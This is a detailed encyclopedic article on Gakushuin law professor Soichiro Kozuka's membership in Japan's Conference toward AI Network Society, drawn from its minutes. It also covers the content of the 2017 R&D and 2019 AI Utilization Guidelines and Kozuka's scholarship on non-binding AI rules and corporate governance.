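# Soichiro Kozuka and the AI guidelines of Japan's Conference toward AI Network Society

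## The expert conference and Kozuka's place in its records

Soichiro Kozuka (小塚荘一郎) is a professor in the law department of Gakushuin University, a private university in Tokyo. In October 2017 he joined the Conference toward AI Network Society (AIネットワーク社会推進会議), a body of outside experts that advises Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (MIC) on artificial intelligence. The conference is best known for two early sets of guidelines. According to MIC's *The Conference toward AI Network Society* (2022), the conference published the Draft AI R&D Guidelines, for developers, in July 2017 and the AI Utilization Guidelines, for those who provide or use AI services, in August 2019.

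Both texts are soft law, meaning written rules that set out how people ought to act but impose no legal duty or penalty. When the conference sought public comment on its 2019 report, one respondent asked it to add the word "non-binding" to the part on the principles. The conference replied, in MIC's *報告書2019（案）に関する意見募集に寄せられた主な意見に対する考え方*, that the report's basic philosophy already described the guidelines as non-binding soft law. It also pointed to a footnote explaining that nobody should apply them word for word, as one would a statute.

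The conference's name comes from "AI networking", the linking of AI systems with one another and with other systems over the internet or other networks. For example, two self-driving cars might negotiate which merges first. A research presentation, *AIネットワークをめぐる競争的エコシステム構築に向けた社会科学研究*, sorts the risks of AI networking into two kinds: the network fails to do what people expect, or it infringes someone's rights and interests. The focus on networks helps explain why a communications ministry took up AI.

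### How the conference arose and how it works

MIC's research arm, the Institute for Information and Communications Policy, ran a first study body on AI networking from February to June 2016. According to the conference's charter, MIC's *ＡＩネットワーク社会推進会議 開催要綱（改）*, that body set out a vision of a human-centred networked society, made a basic assessment of effects and risks, and listed remaining work, including principles for AI development. It published an interim report in April 2016, in time for the G7 information and communications ministers' meeting in Takamatsu, Japan, on 29 and 30 April. At the meeting, the Japanese minister, Sanae Takaichi, distributed a draft of eight items from the interim report and proposed that the OECD and other forums take up the discussion. The other countries agreed. In *Towards AI Network Society*, a presentation to an international audience, MIC official Tsuchiya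 (2018) explains the ministry's view that the discussion has to be international because networks carry AI services across national borders.

MIC then turned the study body into the conference. MIC's chronology (*開催経緯*) dates the first meeting to 31 October 2016. Osamu Sudoh, then a professor at the University of Tokyo, became chair and still holds the post. The conference's first task under its charter was to draft AI development guidelines for use in international discussion. Its other tasks were to assess how AI networking would affect society and the economy, and to study the related social, economic, ethical and legal questions.

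Formally, the conference is a meeting that the institute's director holds. The director picks the chair, the vice-chair and the advisers. The chair calls the meetings, may create subcommittees and decides who sits on them. The institute's research department acts as secretariat. The conference can study, draft and publish, but nothing in its charter empowers it to issue orders, grant licences or impose fines. A binding rule would require a statute from the Diet, Japan's parliament, or action by a ministry under existing statutory powers. The government has never promised to limit itself to what the conference can do. According to MIC's summary, *ＡＩネットワーク社会推進会議（第24回） ＡＩガバナンス検討会（第20回） 合同会議 議事概要* (2023), a ministry official named Takamura told members at a joint meeting in June 2023 that the ministry had not given up on hard law and could still bring in compulsory standards.

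The founding list, MIC's *ＡＩネットワーク社会推進会議 構成員*, has 30 members and four advisers. Most were academics in law, economics, engineering and education. The list also included senior executives of NTT Data, NEC, Fujitsu, IBM Japan and Microsoft Japan, and Noriko Kondo, who ran a group on technology for older people. Two subcommittees with overlapping membership did the detailed work. Susumu Hirano, a professor at Chuo University, led the subcommittee on development principles, and Hideaki Shiroyama of the University of Tokyo led the one on impact assessment. By autumn 2017, after the first guidelines had come out, Hirano was leading a subcommittee with a new name, 環境整備分科会 (roughly "environment subcommittee", meaning the conditions under which people use AI).

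Typically, the secretariat presented papers, members or guests gave talks, and then members commented on the drafts. At the last meeting before the 2017 guidelines came out, held on 25 July 2017, IBM Japan's representative asked that the guidelines refer simply to "AI" and leave artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with a human breadth of ability, to the accompanying report (MIC, *ＡＩネットワーク社会推進会議 第６回 議事概要*, 2017). Several members objected. There is no sign of a vote. Sudoh closed the discussion by announcing that the chair, Hirano, Shiroyama and others would adjust the text and then publish it. Ordinary members could argue for changes, but a few office-holders, among whom Kozuka has never appeared, settled the wording with the secretariat.

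### When Kozuka joined

Kozuka's name is missing from the founding list for the conference and its two subcommittees. It is also missing from all three parts of the list that accompanied the 2017 report (MIC's *ＡＩネットワーク社会推進会議及び分科会構成員一覧*) and from the attendance record of 25 July 2017.

Kozuka's name first comes up at the next meeting, on 19 October 2017. MIC's *ＡＩネットワーク社会推進会議 第７回 議事概要* (2017) records that Kozuka was one of six new members the secretariat announced there. The others were the chief executive of the AI company Araya, a law professor from Osaka, an economist from Tokyo, and two representatives of consumers and households: Tamayo Kimura of the housewives' federation Shufuren and Miki Osada of a national council of regional women's groups. The conference was then shifting its focus from the people who build AI to the people who use it, which is probably why Kimura and Osada were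 added. The secretariat gave no reason for choosing Kozuka. The Draft AI R&D Guidelines were already almost three months old by then, so there is no official trace of Kozuka in the work on them.

MIC's *環境整備分科会・影響評価分科会 合同分科会（第１回）議事概要* (2017) records that on 6 November 2017 the secretariat reported Kozuka's second appointment, to the environment subcommittee. He joined only this subcommittee, while Kimura, Osada and two other newcomers joined both. The difference was small in practice because the two subcommittees held joint sessions. The 2018 membership list, MIC's *ＡＩネットワーク社会推進会議 構成員*, confirms both of Kozuka's seats. It names 41 people on the conference and 45 on the environment subcommittee, so being listed is poor evidence that a member wrote anything.

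### What Kozuka told the conference

The minutes are better evidence because they list each remark under the speaker's name. MIC publishes them as summaries of proceedings (議事概要), which leave out whatever members sent to the secretariat in writing or settled in conversation. But readers can still follow Kozuka's remarks from the months when the conference worked out its first draft of principles for using AI.

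Kozuka spoke twice at the October 2017 meeting. He first questioned the computer scientist Hiroshi Nakagawa, who had given a talk on AI and creative work. Kozuka asked whether giving rights to the human or to the AI would do more to encourage creation, and whether the law should raise its threshold of creativity so that few AI-made works receive copyright. Nakagawa replied that the people who promote creative work need some kind of right so that they can earn from it. Later Kozuka observed that members tended to discuss the use of AI as though it all happened inside Japanese society, and said they should take into account that AI would cross borders. This was already MIC's reason for going to the G7, so the remark supported the conference's course without changing it.

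MIC's *環境整備分科会・影響評価分科会 合同分科会（第３回） 議事概要* (2018) covers the joint session of 21 February 2018, at which Kozuka questioned Masayuki Hatta of an internet users' association. Hatta had argued that consumers need explanations of what AI does more than accountability in the abstract. Kozuka wondered whether this demanded a "strong consumer" who could follow an explanation, when many consumers might simply want products that do no harm, whether or not they understand the algorithm. Hatta answered that the duty to explain was meant for people with little knowledge, and that a business whose AI decides against a customer must give the reason.

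Kozuka also asked the secretariat to sort its long list of problems by type. He distinguished harms to avoid when introducing AI, such as a crash between self-driving cars that fail to negotiate a merge, from cases where AI lets people get around legally protected values. Medical diagnosis raised another difficulty, since the patient may reject the AI's finding when it is correct. Toyoaki Nishida, an adviser to the impact assessment subcommittee, had asked for a similar sorting just before, and Kozuka added the legal distinction between new dangers and threats to what the law already protects.

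The most substantial exchange came on 22 May 2018, and MIC's *環境整備分科会・影響評価分科会 合同分科会（第５回） 議事概要* (2018) reports it at length. The draft's principle of "proper learning" asked users to pay attention to the data from which an AI learns. Toshiya Jitsuzumi of Chuo University doubted that it belonged there. Jitsuzumi argued that telling people to watch for bias in data beforehand achieves nothing, because it comes to light only afterwards, and that some developers use skewed data on purpose to correct an existing bias. Kozuka thought it better to keep the principle, because although how to enforce it was an open problem, it would at least rule out people who use biased data in bad faith.

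George Shishido, Hirano's deputy, then proposed that the text should mention individuals suffering unfair discrimination because of biased data. Kozuka warmly supported this. Kozuka thought it was stronger to warn that bias in data, and perhaps in algorithms, can lead to unfair discrimination than just to instruct people to pay attention to bias in data.

In this exchange, Kozuka took a clear side on the content of a principle, and another member, Tomoaki Watanabe, picked up his argument, citing him by name. This does not establish that Kozuka was the author of the principle or its wording. The draft existed before he spoke, Hideaki Takeda and Tatsuya Kurosaka also wanted to keep the principle, and the wording on discrimination was Shishido's. In his third remark that day, Kozuka said that the chapter on education was much less mature than the one on the principles, and that the difference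 should be marked in the report with smaller type, a different font or an annex.

By 3 July 2018 the public had commented on the draft report. Akemi Yokota worried that the comments showed how little of the report's meaning had got across. MIC's *環境整備分科会・影響評価分科会 合同分科会（第６回） 議事概要* (2018) records that Kozuka asked the secretariat to think about why people had commented and to answer them more fully. For instance, because security and privacy matter for any information technology, the reply should explain where AI raises the risk or calls for a different response. At the same session Watanabe reminded colleagues that the conference relied on soft law, and that readers who mistook the principles for coming regulation might hold back from using AI.

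MIC's *環境整備分科会・影響評価分科会 合同分科会（第４回） 議事概要* (2018) does not list Kozuka among those present at the joint session of 26 April, and MIC's *ＡＩネットワーク社会推進会議 第10回 議事概要* (2018) does not list him at the full conference of 11 July. The conference issued its *報告書２０１８* (2018) on 17 July, with the draft utilization principles in the third chapter. The final guidelines followed about a year later.

Kozuka looked back on that work at the joint meeting of June 2023, when MIC was preparing to merge its guidelines with those of the economy ministry. Members had debated at length which users the AI Utilization Guidelines should cover, and had decided to include business users but not end users. Kozuka said that the use of ChatGPT in schools had now drawn attention to end users, and that the debate had entered a new phase. Kozuka, who had followed the drafting closely, attributed the earlier decision to the group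 and did not claim to have proposed it.

Kozuka's second point in 2023 was about copyright. He argued that strict rules would be self-defeating for Japan if they drove the training of AI models abroad, and asked whether the law could give rights holders a claim to payment instead of a power to forbid training. Takamura answered that a right to payment would undo the existing exception for AI training, and that another government body was handling the question. Records like these minutes are bound to be incomplete. At the same meeting, the secretariat announced that it would revise the guidelines through a standing mailing list, and no meeting summary includes what members wrote there.

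### From the conference to the study group

Kozuka held a seat on the conference for more than seven years. MIC's *AI ネットワーク社会推進会議 構成員* (2025) lists Kozuka among 36 members on 7 March 2025, and MIC's *AIネットワーク社会推進会議（第30回） AIガバナンス検討会（第26回）合同会議 議事概要* (2025) records Kozuka as present that day, with no remark. The next membership list, MIC's *ＡＩネットワーク社会推進会議 構成員* (2025), shows that by 30 September 2025 the conference had shrunk to 25 members and no longer included Kozuka. MIC's *ＡＩネットワーク社会推進会議 構成員* (2026), dated 7 August 2026, does not list Kozuka either.

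Kozuka's departure from the conference looks like a reshuffle rather than a resignation. He had also belonged to the AI Governance Study Group (AIガバナンス検討会), the conference's working body under Hirano, since at least 7 October 2024, the date of the group's own list. Kimura, Nakagawa and Nishida left the conference in the same period, and all three sat with Kozuka in the study group that December. The minutes of joint meetings list people who belong to both bodies only under the conference, so relying on them would date Kozuka's study group membership more than a year too late.

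The study group works mainly on the AI Guidelines for Business, the 2024 text that absorbed the conference's earlier guidelines. Kozuka's remarks there are more pointed than those of 2018. MIC's *ＡＩネットワーク社会推進会議 ＡＩガバナンス検討会（第28回） 議事概要* (2025) reports that on 2 December 2025 the group discussed AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with some autonomy. Kozuka was content to leave liability for accidents to another panel, but wanted the guidelines to cover how contracts divide risk. The draft listed "human approval" as a safeguard for both providers and users. Kozuka pointed out that for a provider, this means terms of service that make it possible for a human to approve what the agent does.

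Kozuka also raised the Friends Group of the Hiroshima AI Process, through which countries outside the G7 support AI rules that the G7 began under Japan's presidency in 2023. He asked what would happen if its members wanted the rules changed. The MIC negotiator Teramura replied that any change needs the consent of every G7 member, though Japan can carry the group's views into G7 meetings. Kozuka took this to mean that the formal hierarchy would remain, with Japan as go-between, and thought the two sides might one day diverge.

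Kozuka's remark with the most legal weight came on 12 March 2026 and is recorded in MIC's *AIネットワーク社会推進会議(第32回) AIガバナンス検討会(第30回) 合同会議 議事概要* (2026). Kozuka said that developers of self-driving cars and similar systems fear civil and even criminal liability. Both usually depend on negligence, which is judged by the steps the developer took, so a developer who followed steps that society accepts as proper should not count as negligent. Kozuka therefore wanted MIC to present the guidelines, above all the part for developers, as a statement of those steps, and to revise them with that use in mind. In May 2018, Kozuka had defended a principle that nobody could yet enforce, arguing that it would identify those acting in bad faith. The 2026 argument is more ambitious because the guidelines would also protect those who had taken care.

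Hirano agreed. Japan's Civil Code does not define negligence, and courts have judged it by the ordinary rules of society. The steps in the guidelines could become such rules. Hirano added that, for now, there is little case law on AI, so lawyers have to reason by analogy.

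## What the guidelines of 2017 and 2019 say

The 2024 guidelines, which Kozuka wanted to present as a statement of proper care, merge and update three older sets, two of them from the conference, according to MIC and the economy ministry's *AI事業者ガイドライン（第1.0版）概要* (2024). Whether a court could use such texts to judge a developer depends on how definite they are. The conference's texts became more definite, from a one-page list in 2016 to a commentary of more than 40 slides in 2019, but the conference left several hard choices to companies.

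### From eight principles to nine

In April 2016, Japan distributed a sheet to the G7 ministers, MIC's *Proposal of Discussion toward Formulation of AI R&D Guideline*. It lists eight principles, with a line or two on each: transparency, user assistance, controllability, security, safety, privacy, ethics and accountability. MIC proposed to develop them into an international guideline, using the OECD's existing guidelines on privacy and security as a reference.

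In December 2016 the conference's secretariat divided the drafting into eleven topics. One was a possible ninth principle, collaboration, still marked "provisional". Another was what users of AI should keep in mind, so the idea of guidance for users predates the 2017 text. The secretariat also proposed treating a company that runs a service on AI it built itself as a developer, and one that runs a service on somebody else's AI as a user. Public consultation on these topics ran until 31 January 2017.

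MIC published the Draft AI R&D Guidelines on 28 July 2017 as part of the conference's yearly report (MIC, *Release of the Report 2017 of the Conference toward AI Network Society*, 2017). Collaboration was now the first of nine principles: developers should pay attention to whether their systems can connect and work with others. Tsuchiya groups the principles by purpose, with collaboration promoting the benefits of AI, user assistance and accountability helping people accept it, and the other six reducing its risks.

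The 2017 wording was also milder. In 2016 the principle of controllability was "ensuring controllability of the AI network system by humans". In 2017 developers were to "pay attention to" controllability, and the same phrase replaced "ensuring" in the principles of transparency and security. The change fits the conference's aims for the 2017 text, which include neutrality between technologies and avoiding excessive burdens on developers.

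The conference explained each principle in an overview of the draft report, *報告書2017（案）* (2017), a month before publication. Under the controllability principle, developers should try to verify in advance that the system meets its specification and validate that it suits its purpose. As far as the technology allows, they should also make sure that supervision and intervention would work. The supervisor may be a human or another trustworthy AI, whereas the 2016 version had only humans in control. Judging by the conference's list of future research, such a supervisor would monitor and warn other AI systems, stop them, disconnect them from the network or repair them.

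Transparency consists of verifiability and explainability. A system is verifiable if somebody can check what went into it and what came out, and explainable if somebody can give a reason for the result. If a bank keeps a complete log, somebody can check the inputs and output behind a refused loan, but the bank may still be unable to explain the refusal. Under the guidelines, developers should attend to both to a reasonable extent, given the technology and its use.

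The safety principle concerns harm to the life, body or property of users and third parties "through actuators or other devices". An actuator is a part that turns a signal into movement, such as a motor or a brake, so the principle is mainly about machines that act on the physical world. Developers should test their systems in advance. They should also work on intrinsic safety, which removes a hazard from the design (for example, by making a robot arm too weak to injure anyone), and functional safety, which adds a device to control the hazard (such as a sensor that stops the arm). If an AI makes decisions about people's safety, as when a self-driving car must choose between two dangerous manoeuvres, its developers should try to explain the thinking behind the design to users and others.

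Under ethics, the 2017 text says developers should take what measures the technology allows to prevent unfair discrimination caused by prejudice in the training data. Under security and privacy, they should build in protection during development. To assist users, they should provide timely information, usable controls and real opportunities to choose. Under accountability, they should explain the system's technical characteristics and listen to the people it affects.

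### Why users needed a text of their own

All of this addresses the people who build AI. But an AI system can keep learning after delivery, and its outputs or even its program may then change. The conference's *Draft AI Utilization Principles* (2018) gives this as the reason for a second text. Suppose a bank buys a system for examining loan applications and trains it further on its own records. The developer's tests cover the system as delivered, so if the bank's records are skewed, the bank may be the only one able to notice what the system has learned from them.

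The electronics industry association JEITA also raised the problem in *Toward Social Implementation of Artificial Intelligence to Realize SDGs and Society 5.0* (2018), warning that AI products might bring users unexpected disadvantages after launch. It accepted that a provider's responsibility continues after the sale and called for systems to record and monitor unnatural behaviour.

The draft of July 2018 already had the ten principles of the final guidelines, but much of the detail was still in the form of questions, such as when and to what extent a company should keep records, explain a decision or have a human review it. The conference listed four possible criteria for human review: the rights at stake, the reliability of the AI compared with a human, the time available, and the ability of the person who would decide. In 2019 it added a fifth, which distinguishes, for example, a human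 handling individual applications from an AI handling them in bulk.

Some of the principles changed in 2019. The 2018 version of fairness protected individuals from unfair discrimination. The 2019 version also protects groups, and under it companies should watch for bias in the AI's judgements. Accountability, which at first applied to service providers and business users, became a principle for all users. The conference also dropped the category of "indirect users", such as patients whose doctor uses a medical AI. Under the 2019 definitions, such a patient would probably count as a third party.

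### The ten principles and the people they address

The final text came out on 9 August 2019. The conference's *Overview of 2019 Report* (2019) places it beneath the Social Principles of Human-Centric AI, which the Japanese government had adopted that March. Those principles encourage each developer and business to set rules of its own, and the AI Utilization Guidelines are a reference for doing so. They contain ten principles:

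| Principle | Addressed to | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Proper utilization | Users | Use AI in a proper scope and manner, with a proper division of roles between humans and AI and among users |
| Data quality | Users, data providers | Pay attention to the quality of the data from which AI learns |
| Collaboration | Service providers, business users, data providers; partly all users | Pay attention to how AI systems work together; all users should consider that networking can cause or amplify risks |
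| Safety | Users | Avoid harm to life, body or property through actuators or other devices |
| Security | Users, data providers | Pay attention to the security of AI |
| Privacy | Users, data providers | Avoid infringing the privacy of users or others |
| Human dignity and individual autonomy | Users | Respect both when using AI |
| Fairness | Service providers, business users, data providers | Watch for bias and avoid unfair discrimination against individuals and groups |
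| Transparency | Service providers, business users | Pay attention to the verifiability of inputs and outputs and to explainability |
| Accountability | Users | Make efforts to be accountable to stakeholders |

The principle of "proper learning" that Kozuka defended in May 2018 is officially called "data quality" in English. Controllability and user assistance, both on the lists of 2016 and 2017, are no longer separate principles. Much of what controllability covered is now included as human intervention under proper utilization and as emergency measures under safety.

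"Users" here include both AI service providers, who offer AI services to others as a business, and end users, who do not. End users are either business users, who use AI in their work, or consumer users. Developers, who carry out research and development, and data providers, who supply data for other people's AI, are separate classes. One company can belong to several classes. The 2018 draft gives the example of a self-driving taxi. The car's manufacturer is a developer, and also a service provider if it keeps updating the car. The taxi company is a service provider, the passenger is an end user, and a pedestrian is a third party.

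The conference expects different levels of care depending on who operates the AI. A business user of a system run by someone else need not be as watchful as one that runs its own, but it should promptly ask the developer or provider to act when something is wrong. Consumers who operate AI themselves may have to take as much care as a company.

The conference asked less of most consumers than of companies. Its detailed commentary, *ＡＩ利活用原則の各論点に対する詳説* (2019), puts the guidance for companies in the main text and the guidance for consumers in boxes marked "reference". The conference "expects" companies to do things that it mostly calls "desirable" for consumers. This fits Kozuka's recollection in 2023 that the guidelines left out end users, if Kozuka meant consumers.

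The conference broke the ten principles down into 27 points and drew up a table of when to consider each one. The table has four phases for those who operate AI (building the AI, implementing it in a system, deployment, and operation) and three for those who do not (before use, during use, and data collection). It lists fair representation of the population in the data as a concern in all seven phases, and explainability in only one. A company can use the table as a checklist for each stage of a project, but the table does not specify how much to do at each stage.

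### The example of the self-driving car

Two worked examples show how the principles apply to the phases. One is a system that judges from images whether someone might commit a crime, and the other is a self-driving car.

Under the principle of safety, a company building the car's system should make the design fail-safe, so that it leads to a safe state when something goes wrong. The commentary applies this to the whole machine, because engineers may be unable to guarantee the safety of the AI part. It suggests that a system other than the AI can secure safety while evidence about the AI builds up from experience in operation. Its example is a care robot in which the AI handles only basic control and a separate unit is dedicated to the emergency stop. The equivalent in a car might be a brake that works regardless of the AI's output. In the same phase, the company should also protect the car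 against hacking with measures that are reasonable for the technology of the time.

At deployment, the company should tell people under what conditions control passes from the AI to a human. The commentary is unusually firm that it must be clear in advance who is responsible before, during and after the switch. The conference also expects providers to explain to end users how the switch works and to give any necessary training. A driver who gets two seconds' warning after watching a film for an hour has little control, and two of the conference's criteria for human review, the time available and the person's ability, apply directly to that situation. The company should also share at deployment what it will do if a safety or security failure occurs.

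Once the car is on the road, the company should supply updates. If it finds a defect before an update is ready, it should inform and warn end users. Updates can also create risks. In the commentary's example, a household appliance's new software is no longer compatible with the robot that manages the home. A car that negotiates with other cars could have the same problem. The principle of collaboration therefore applies throughout, and developers and operators should support common data formats and protocols and prevent a fault in one system from spreading to the rest.

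After an accident, the company should be able to explain what the AI did, which requires it to have kept logs. For uses that endanger life, the commentary suggests recording more often, more precisely and for longer. The first response may include restoring an earlier version of the system and, where possible, using a kill switch or disconnecting the system from the network. The next steps are to report to those concerned and pay compensation, which insurance can make easier. If the damage is serious, the conference suggests that an independent body investigate the cause.

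The case gives specific precautions but does not settle who pays. The conference still listed how to share responsibility among manufacturer, operator and driver as a question for future study.

### What the conference left open

The transparency principle does not require anyone to reveal algorithms, source code or training data, according to a note that the conference attached to it in 2017 and kept in 2019. The note adds that anyone interpreting the principle should take privacy and trade secrets into account. Decisions can still be explained, and the commentary mentions four ways to help do this: choosing a model that people can read, showing which features or training examples weighed most in a particular result, recording where the data came from, and changing the inputs slightly to see how the output changes. A bank could therefore tell an applicant that income and existing debt decided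 the matter, and keep its code secret. The conference went further for government bodies and suggested contracts that limit what a supplier may withhold.

The conference defined accountability as being able to explain the meaning of and reason for a judgement, and to compensate as needed, after making clear who is responsible. But users need only "make efforts" towards this, and an injured person has no claim to compensation under the guidelines. Companies should also publish a policy stating that they use AI, how they use it, what the risks are and whom to contact. The commentary relaxes this if the AI is only an analytical tool or a human actually makes the final decision.

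Fairness poses a different difficulty because its definitions conflict. The commentary lists several, using hiring as the example. "Demographic parity" means that the system selects men and women at the same rate. "Equalized odds" means that its error rates do not depend on sex. If 60 of 100 male applicants and 30 of 100 female applicants were suitable, a system that classified every applicant correctly would satisfy equalized odds, but it would fail demographic parity because it would select twice as many men. The conference asks companies to decide which attributes are sensitive and which standard applies.

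The conference's overview ends with a diagram of such tensions. Stronger protection of privacy can make an AI less accurate, because informative data are harder to obtain. Making an AI explainable can reduce accuracy, raise costs and expose private or security-related information. Removing bias can distort the data, and collecting enough data to represent everyone can endanger privacy. Logs that help explain a car accident also record where people went. The conference gave no order of priority. On logs, the commentary advises a balance that suits the social context and the use. This flexibility is sensible for guidelines that cover everything from cars to hiring, but it makes them hard to apply as a standard of care, since two companies could strike opposite balances and both claim to have followed the text.

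### Objections from industry

Companies worried less about these gaps than about the effect of having guidelines at all. Some of the 2017 wording would have reassured them, such as the promise of no excessive burden and the note on source code. In an attachment to its draft report, the conference had also replied to the main comments from the January consultation. But members still disagreed about what the guidelines should cover, as IBM Japan's request about artificial general intelligence had shown.

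Preferred Networks, a Tokyo company known for its work on deep learning, had representatives on the conference's founding list. The lists in the June 2017 draft report no longer include them and give no reason. In May 2018 the company sent an opinion to the government council that was preparing the Social Principles, criticizing how officials discussed AI. The company argued that "AI" can refer to a field of research or to intelligent systems in general, and that anyone who means the latter must specify which systems, because the substance of the debate depends on them. It treated artificial general intelligence as a separate case whose technical feasibility was not yet in sight. This criticism does not explain why the company's representatives were no longer listed.

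Definitions came up again when the conference consulted on its 2018 draft. One respondent wanted tighter definitions, and realistic use cases in place of "fanciful" ones. The same respondent opposed improvised soft law as unpredictable and bad for investment, and preferred well-designed binding rules if there had to be rules at all. The conference replied that AI was in its infancy and legislation might stifle it, so shared good practice and non-binding guidelines were better. In reply to another comment, it said the draft principles were for international discussion and were not meant to regulate or restrain businesses in Japan.

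In May 2019 the AI task force of Keidanren, Japan's main business federation, wrote that it understood the guidelines to be non-binding soft law but feared they would still discourage companies from using AI. It argued that many of the principles did not apply in many fields, yet the title "AI Utilization Guidelines" gave the impression that a company had to satisfy every item. It proposed calling the document a study of "points at issue" instead, and asked for a clearer boundary between AI and ordinary information technology.

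The formal consultation then ran from 15 June to 2 July and drew 15 submissions, seven from organisations and eight from individuals. The conference kept the title. Its final overview defines AI systems as "systems that incorporate AI software as a component", which does little to distinguish AI from ordinary software.

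## Kozuka's own writings and statements on non-binding AI rules

The conference assured companies that its guidelines were non-binding. Kozuka worked within that decision as a member and has examined in his scholarship what it can achieve. His main text on the subject is "A Governance Framework for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence", a 2019 article in the *Uniform Law Review*. Kozuka starts with the new problems that AI creates for governance and reviews private, national and international efforts to deal with them. He then compares how Japan and Europe, which he treats as relatively advanced, respond to these problems. Finally, he considers whether the world needs to harmonize such efforts and what lawyers can do globally. Between 2018 and 2022 he took up the same questions in other articles, talks and a blog post, and his views on some of them changed.

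### Why AI needs governance of its own

In his 2022 blog post *Corporate governance for the responsible use of AI*, Kozuka traces the problem to deep learning, the technique behind most current AI. A deep learning system finds correlations in data that people can hardly see, which makes its decisions hard to review, especially if it keeps learning after delivery. Consumers then cannot be sure that the provider has not manipulated a decision it attributes to the AI. Even if they trust the system, biased data may have skewed it.

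Companies could explain what their AI systems do, but Kozuka accepts this remedy only up to a point. A complete explanation would require a company to disclose a huge number of parameters (the numerical settings inside the system) in a form people can read, and much of the benefit of using AI would disappear. So somebody has to decide how much to explain and how closely humans should supervise. Kozuka borrows a scheme from the Singapore government with three options: a human makes every final decision, the AI decides alone, or the AI decides while a human watches and can step in. The choice depends on how much harm a wrong decision would do and how likely it is. For example, an AI that recommends songs could run alone, while one that refuses loans might need human supervision.

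Kozuka gives this decision to the company's top management. His argument shows that somebody must strike a balance, but a legislature could also do it, at least for the most dangerous uses.

### How Kozuka reads the Japanese guidelines

In *Japan's Response to New Technologies* (2018), Kozuka calls the Draft AI R&D Guidelines "state-induced self-regulation", meaning that industry governs itself at the government's prompting. He had found the same pattern elsewhere in Japan, in cases where a statute delegates rule-making to an industry or an industry commits itself to one interpretation of a statute. There was no statute yet for AI. The Asilomar principles, a well-known statement by researchers and industry leaders, were also non-binding but purely private.

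Like the conference, Kozuka attributes Japan's choice of non-binding rules to a fear of stifling the technology. He also cites the need to win the public's trust and Japan's legal tradition. Some European countries have responded to new technologies with strict liability, under which an operator pays for damage even if it was not negligent. Japan has seldom imposed strict liability in advance. Mining and nuclear power are exceptions, while the pollution laws of the 1970s came after the damage was widespread. Kozuka was therefore not surprised that nobody proposed strict liability for AI.

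He then turns to what the drafters left out. They mention "risk" several times but avoid mentioning liability, and they do not discuss enforcement. They want developers to build in safety, security and privacy "by design", but do not consider what should happen to a developer who fails to do so. Kozuka mostly describes these omissions, but he criticizes the emphasis on explanation, which could suggest that a developer has done enough by explaining the system and that the user then carries all the risk. He argues that accountability is more than a duty to explain, and that a provider may have to answer for the results whether or not it explained anything. The conference's 2019 definition of accountability, which includes compensation, is closer to his view, but this does not show that he wrote it.

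Kozuka offers what he admits is a guess about why a government would produce such a text instead of leaving the matter to industry. Because all nine principles address developers, he suggests the aim may have been to give them a "safe harbour", a set of steps that protects whoever follows them. He adds that following the guidelines might not exempt a developer from liability, but could show that the developer had no bad motive. His request to MIC in March 2026 went further, because a developer without bad motives can still be negligent. It also stated what he himself wanted, whereas in 2018 he was interpreting other people's intentions.

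Kozuka writes about "the drafters" throughout as a group that does not include him, which fits the official record of when he joined. He mentions that a few new members joined after the 2017 report, but does not say that he was one of them.

The guidelines leave existing liability law in place. Kozuka notes that a lawyer might see grounds for liability if a developer neglected the advance testing they recommend. The guidelines could therefore help a developer who followed them and count against one who did not, so the worries of Japanese business have some basis. Kozuka also points out that other bodies were dealing with liability directly. For self-driving cars, a transport ministry study group concluded in March 2018 that the existing law on car accidents needed some changes but no radical restructuring.

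### Europe, Japan and the case for common rules

In early 2021 Kozuka still saw Japan and Europe as taking the same approach. He said so in a talk later published in *Corporate Governance in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Steffek and Sumida, 2025), citing his 2019 article in support. Both wanted companies to adopt principles for "human-centred" AI, meaning AI that serves people and does not control them, and to use those principles as a standard reference.

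By 2022 he had changed this assessment. In the blog post, Kozuka writes that governments agreed on the principles but then diverged. The European Union proposed a regulation because it believed that voluntary commitments needed to be supplemented with binding rules. Japan published further guidance on how to put the principles into practice and encouraged companies to share what worked. Kozuka does not say which approach is right, but the rest of the post is about what company managers should do, the question that the Japanese approach raises.

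Kozuka's case for harmonization is mainly practical. Networked AI crosses borders, so a safe harbour recognized only by Japan is of limited use to a developer. He considered it exceptional for Japan to take the lead internationally, given what he saw as its usually reactive and selective approach to harmonizing law. He also noticed that the drafters had left out anything specifically Japanese, such as the country's supposed love of robots, which would have been useless or even a hindrance in a global debate.

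He later praised the conference for this effort, writing that its two sets of principles had prompted the OECD's May 2019 recommendation on AI. This is the judgement of someone who was then a member. His 2022 account also suggests that agreement on principles does little to determine which rules governments choose, since governments with very similar principles went on to choose different kinds.

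### What companies and their lawyers can do

Without a statute, something else has to make companies act. In slides for a research group in May 2020, which MIC published, Kozuka said roughly that non-binding rules are meaningless unless they are implemented. He compared the problem to that of companies that held certificates under international standards but still damaged the environment.

Kozuka's favourite example is a new song that the public broadcaster NHK created with AI in 2019, in the voice of Misora Hibari, a star singer who had died thirty years earlier. A well-known artist called the result blasphemy. NHK had consulted the singer's son, her fan club and a lyricist who had worked with her, and reported that they had all agreed. Kozuka was less interested in whether the song was in good taste than in who made the final decision. In the talk that Steffek and Sumida published, he argues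 that if everyone decides together, nobody takes responsibility.

Kozuka (2020), in *Implementation of AI principles by commercial entities*, argues that boards should treat the AI principles as part of corporate governance, the system by which a company's managers are directed and held to account. He writes that companies tend to treat a new demand as a matter of either legal compliance or corporate social responsibility, the good works they do beyond what the law requires. The AI principles do not fit under compliance, because they are not law and because they ask for things, such as transparency, that often match no legal duty. Social responsibility is also a poor fit if a company treats it as something for when business is good. In the full text in MIC's journal, he draws a comparison with cybersecurity, which official guidance already describes as a duty of management even though it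 costs money and earns none. Among companies with AI policies, he singles out Fujitsu, where a committee under the president handles human rights questions about AI.

This raises an objection from company law, since managers are supposed to increase the value of the company for its shareholders. Kozuka replies that shareholders gain in the long run if the public accepts AI, and that companies should not make outsiders bear the harm their business causes, whether pollution or the erosion of people's rights. In his 2019 book *AIの時代と法* ("The Age of AI and the Law"), he had argued that the Japanese habit of considering employees and society as well as shareholders might suit an age of AI. In the article he stands by this but warns that managers who answer to everybody can use one group's interests as an excuse for neglecting another's, and may end up protecting themselves. He did not want AI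 governance to become a pretext for halting Japan's corporate reforms.

For lawyers, the practical work is mostly in contracts. A large company that orders an algorithm from a small one can write the AI principles into the contract, with rights to inspect and terminate, which makes the principles binding between the two parties. Kozuka warns that Japanese law on subcontracting and standard terms may limit such clauses, and that a foreign supplier may be subject to mandatory rules that conflict with them. In that case, he suggests that all the companies in the supply chain discuss the principles and accept them voluntarily, which again leaves the principles non-binding.

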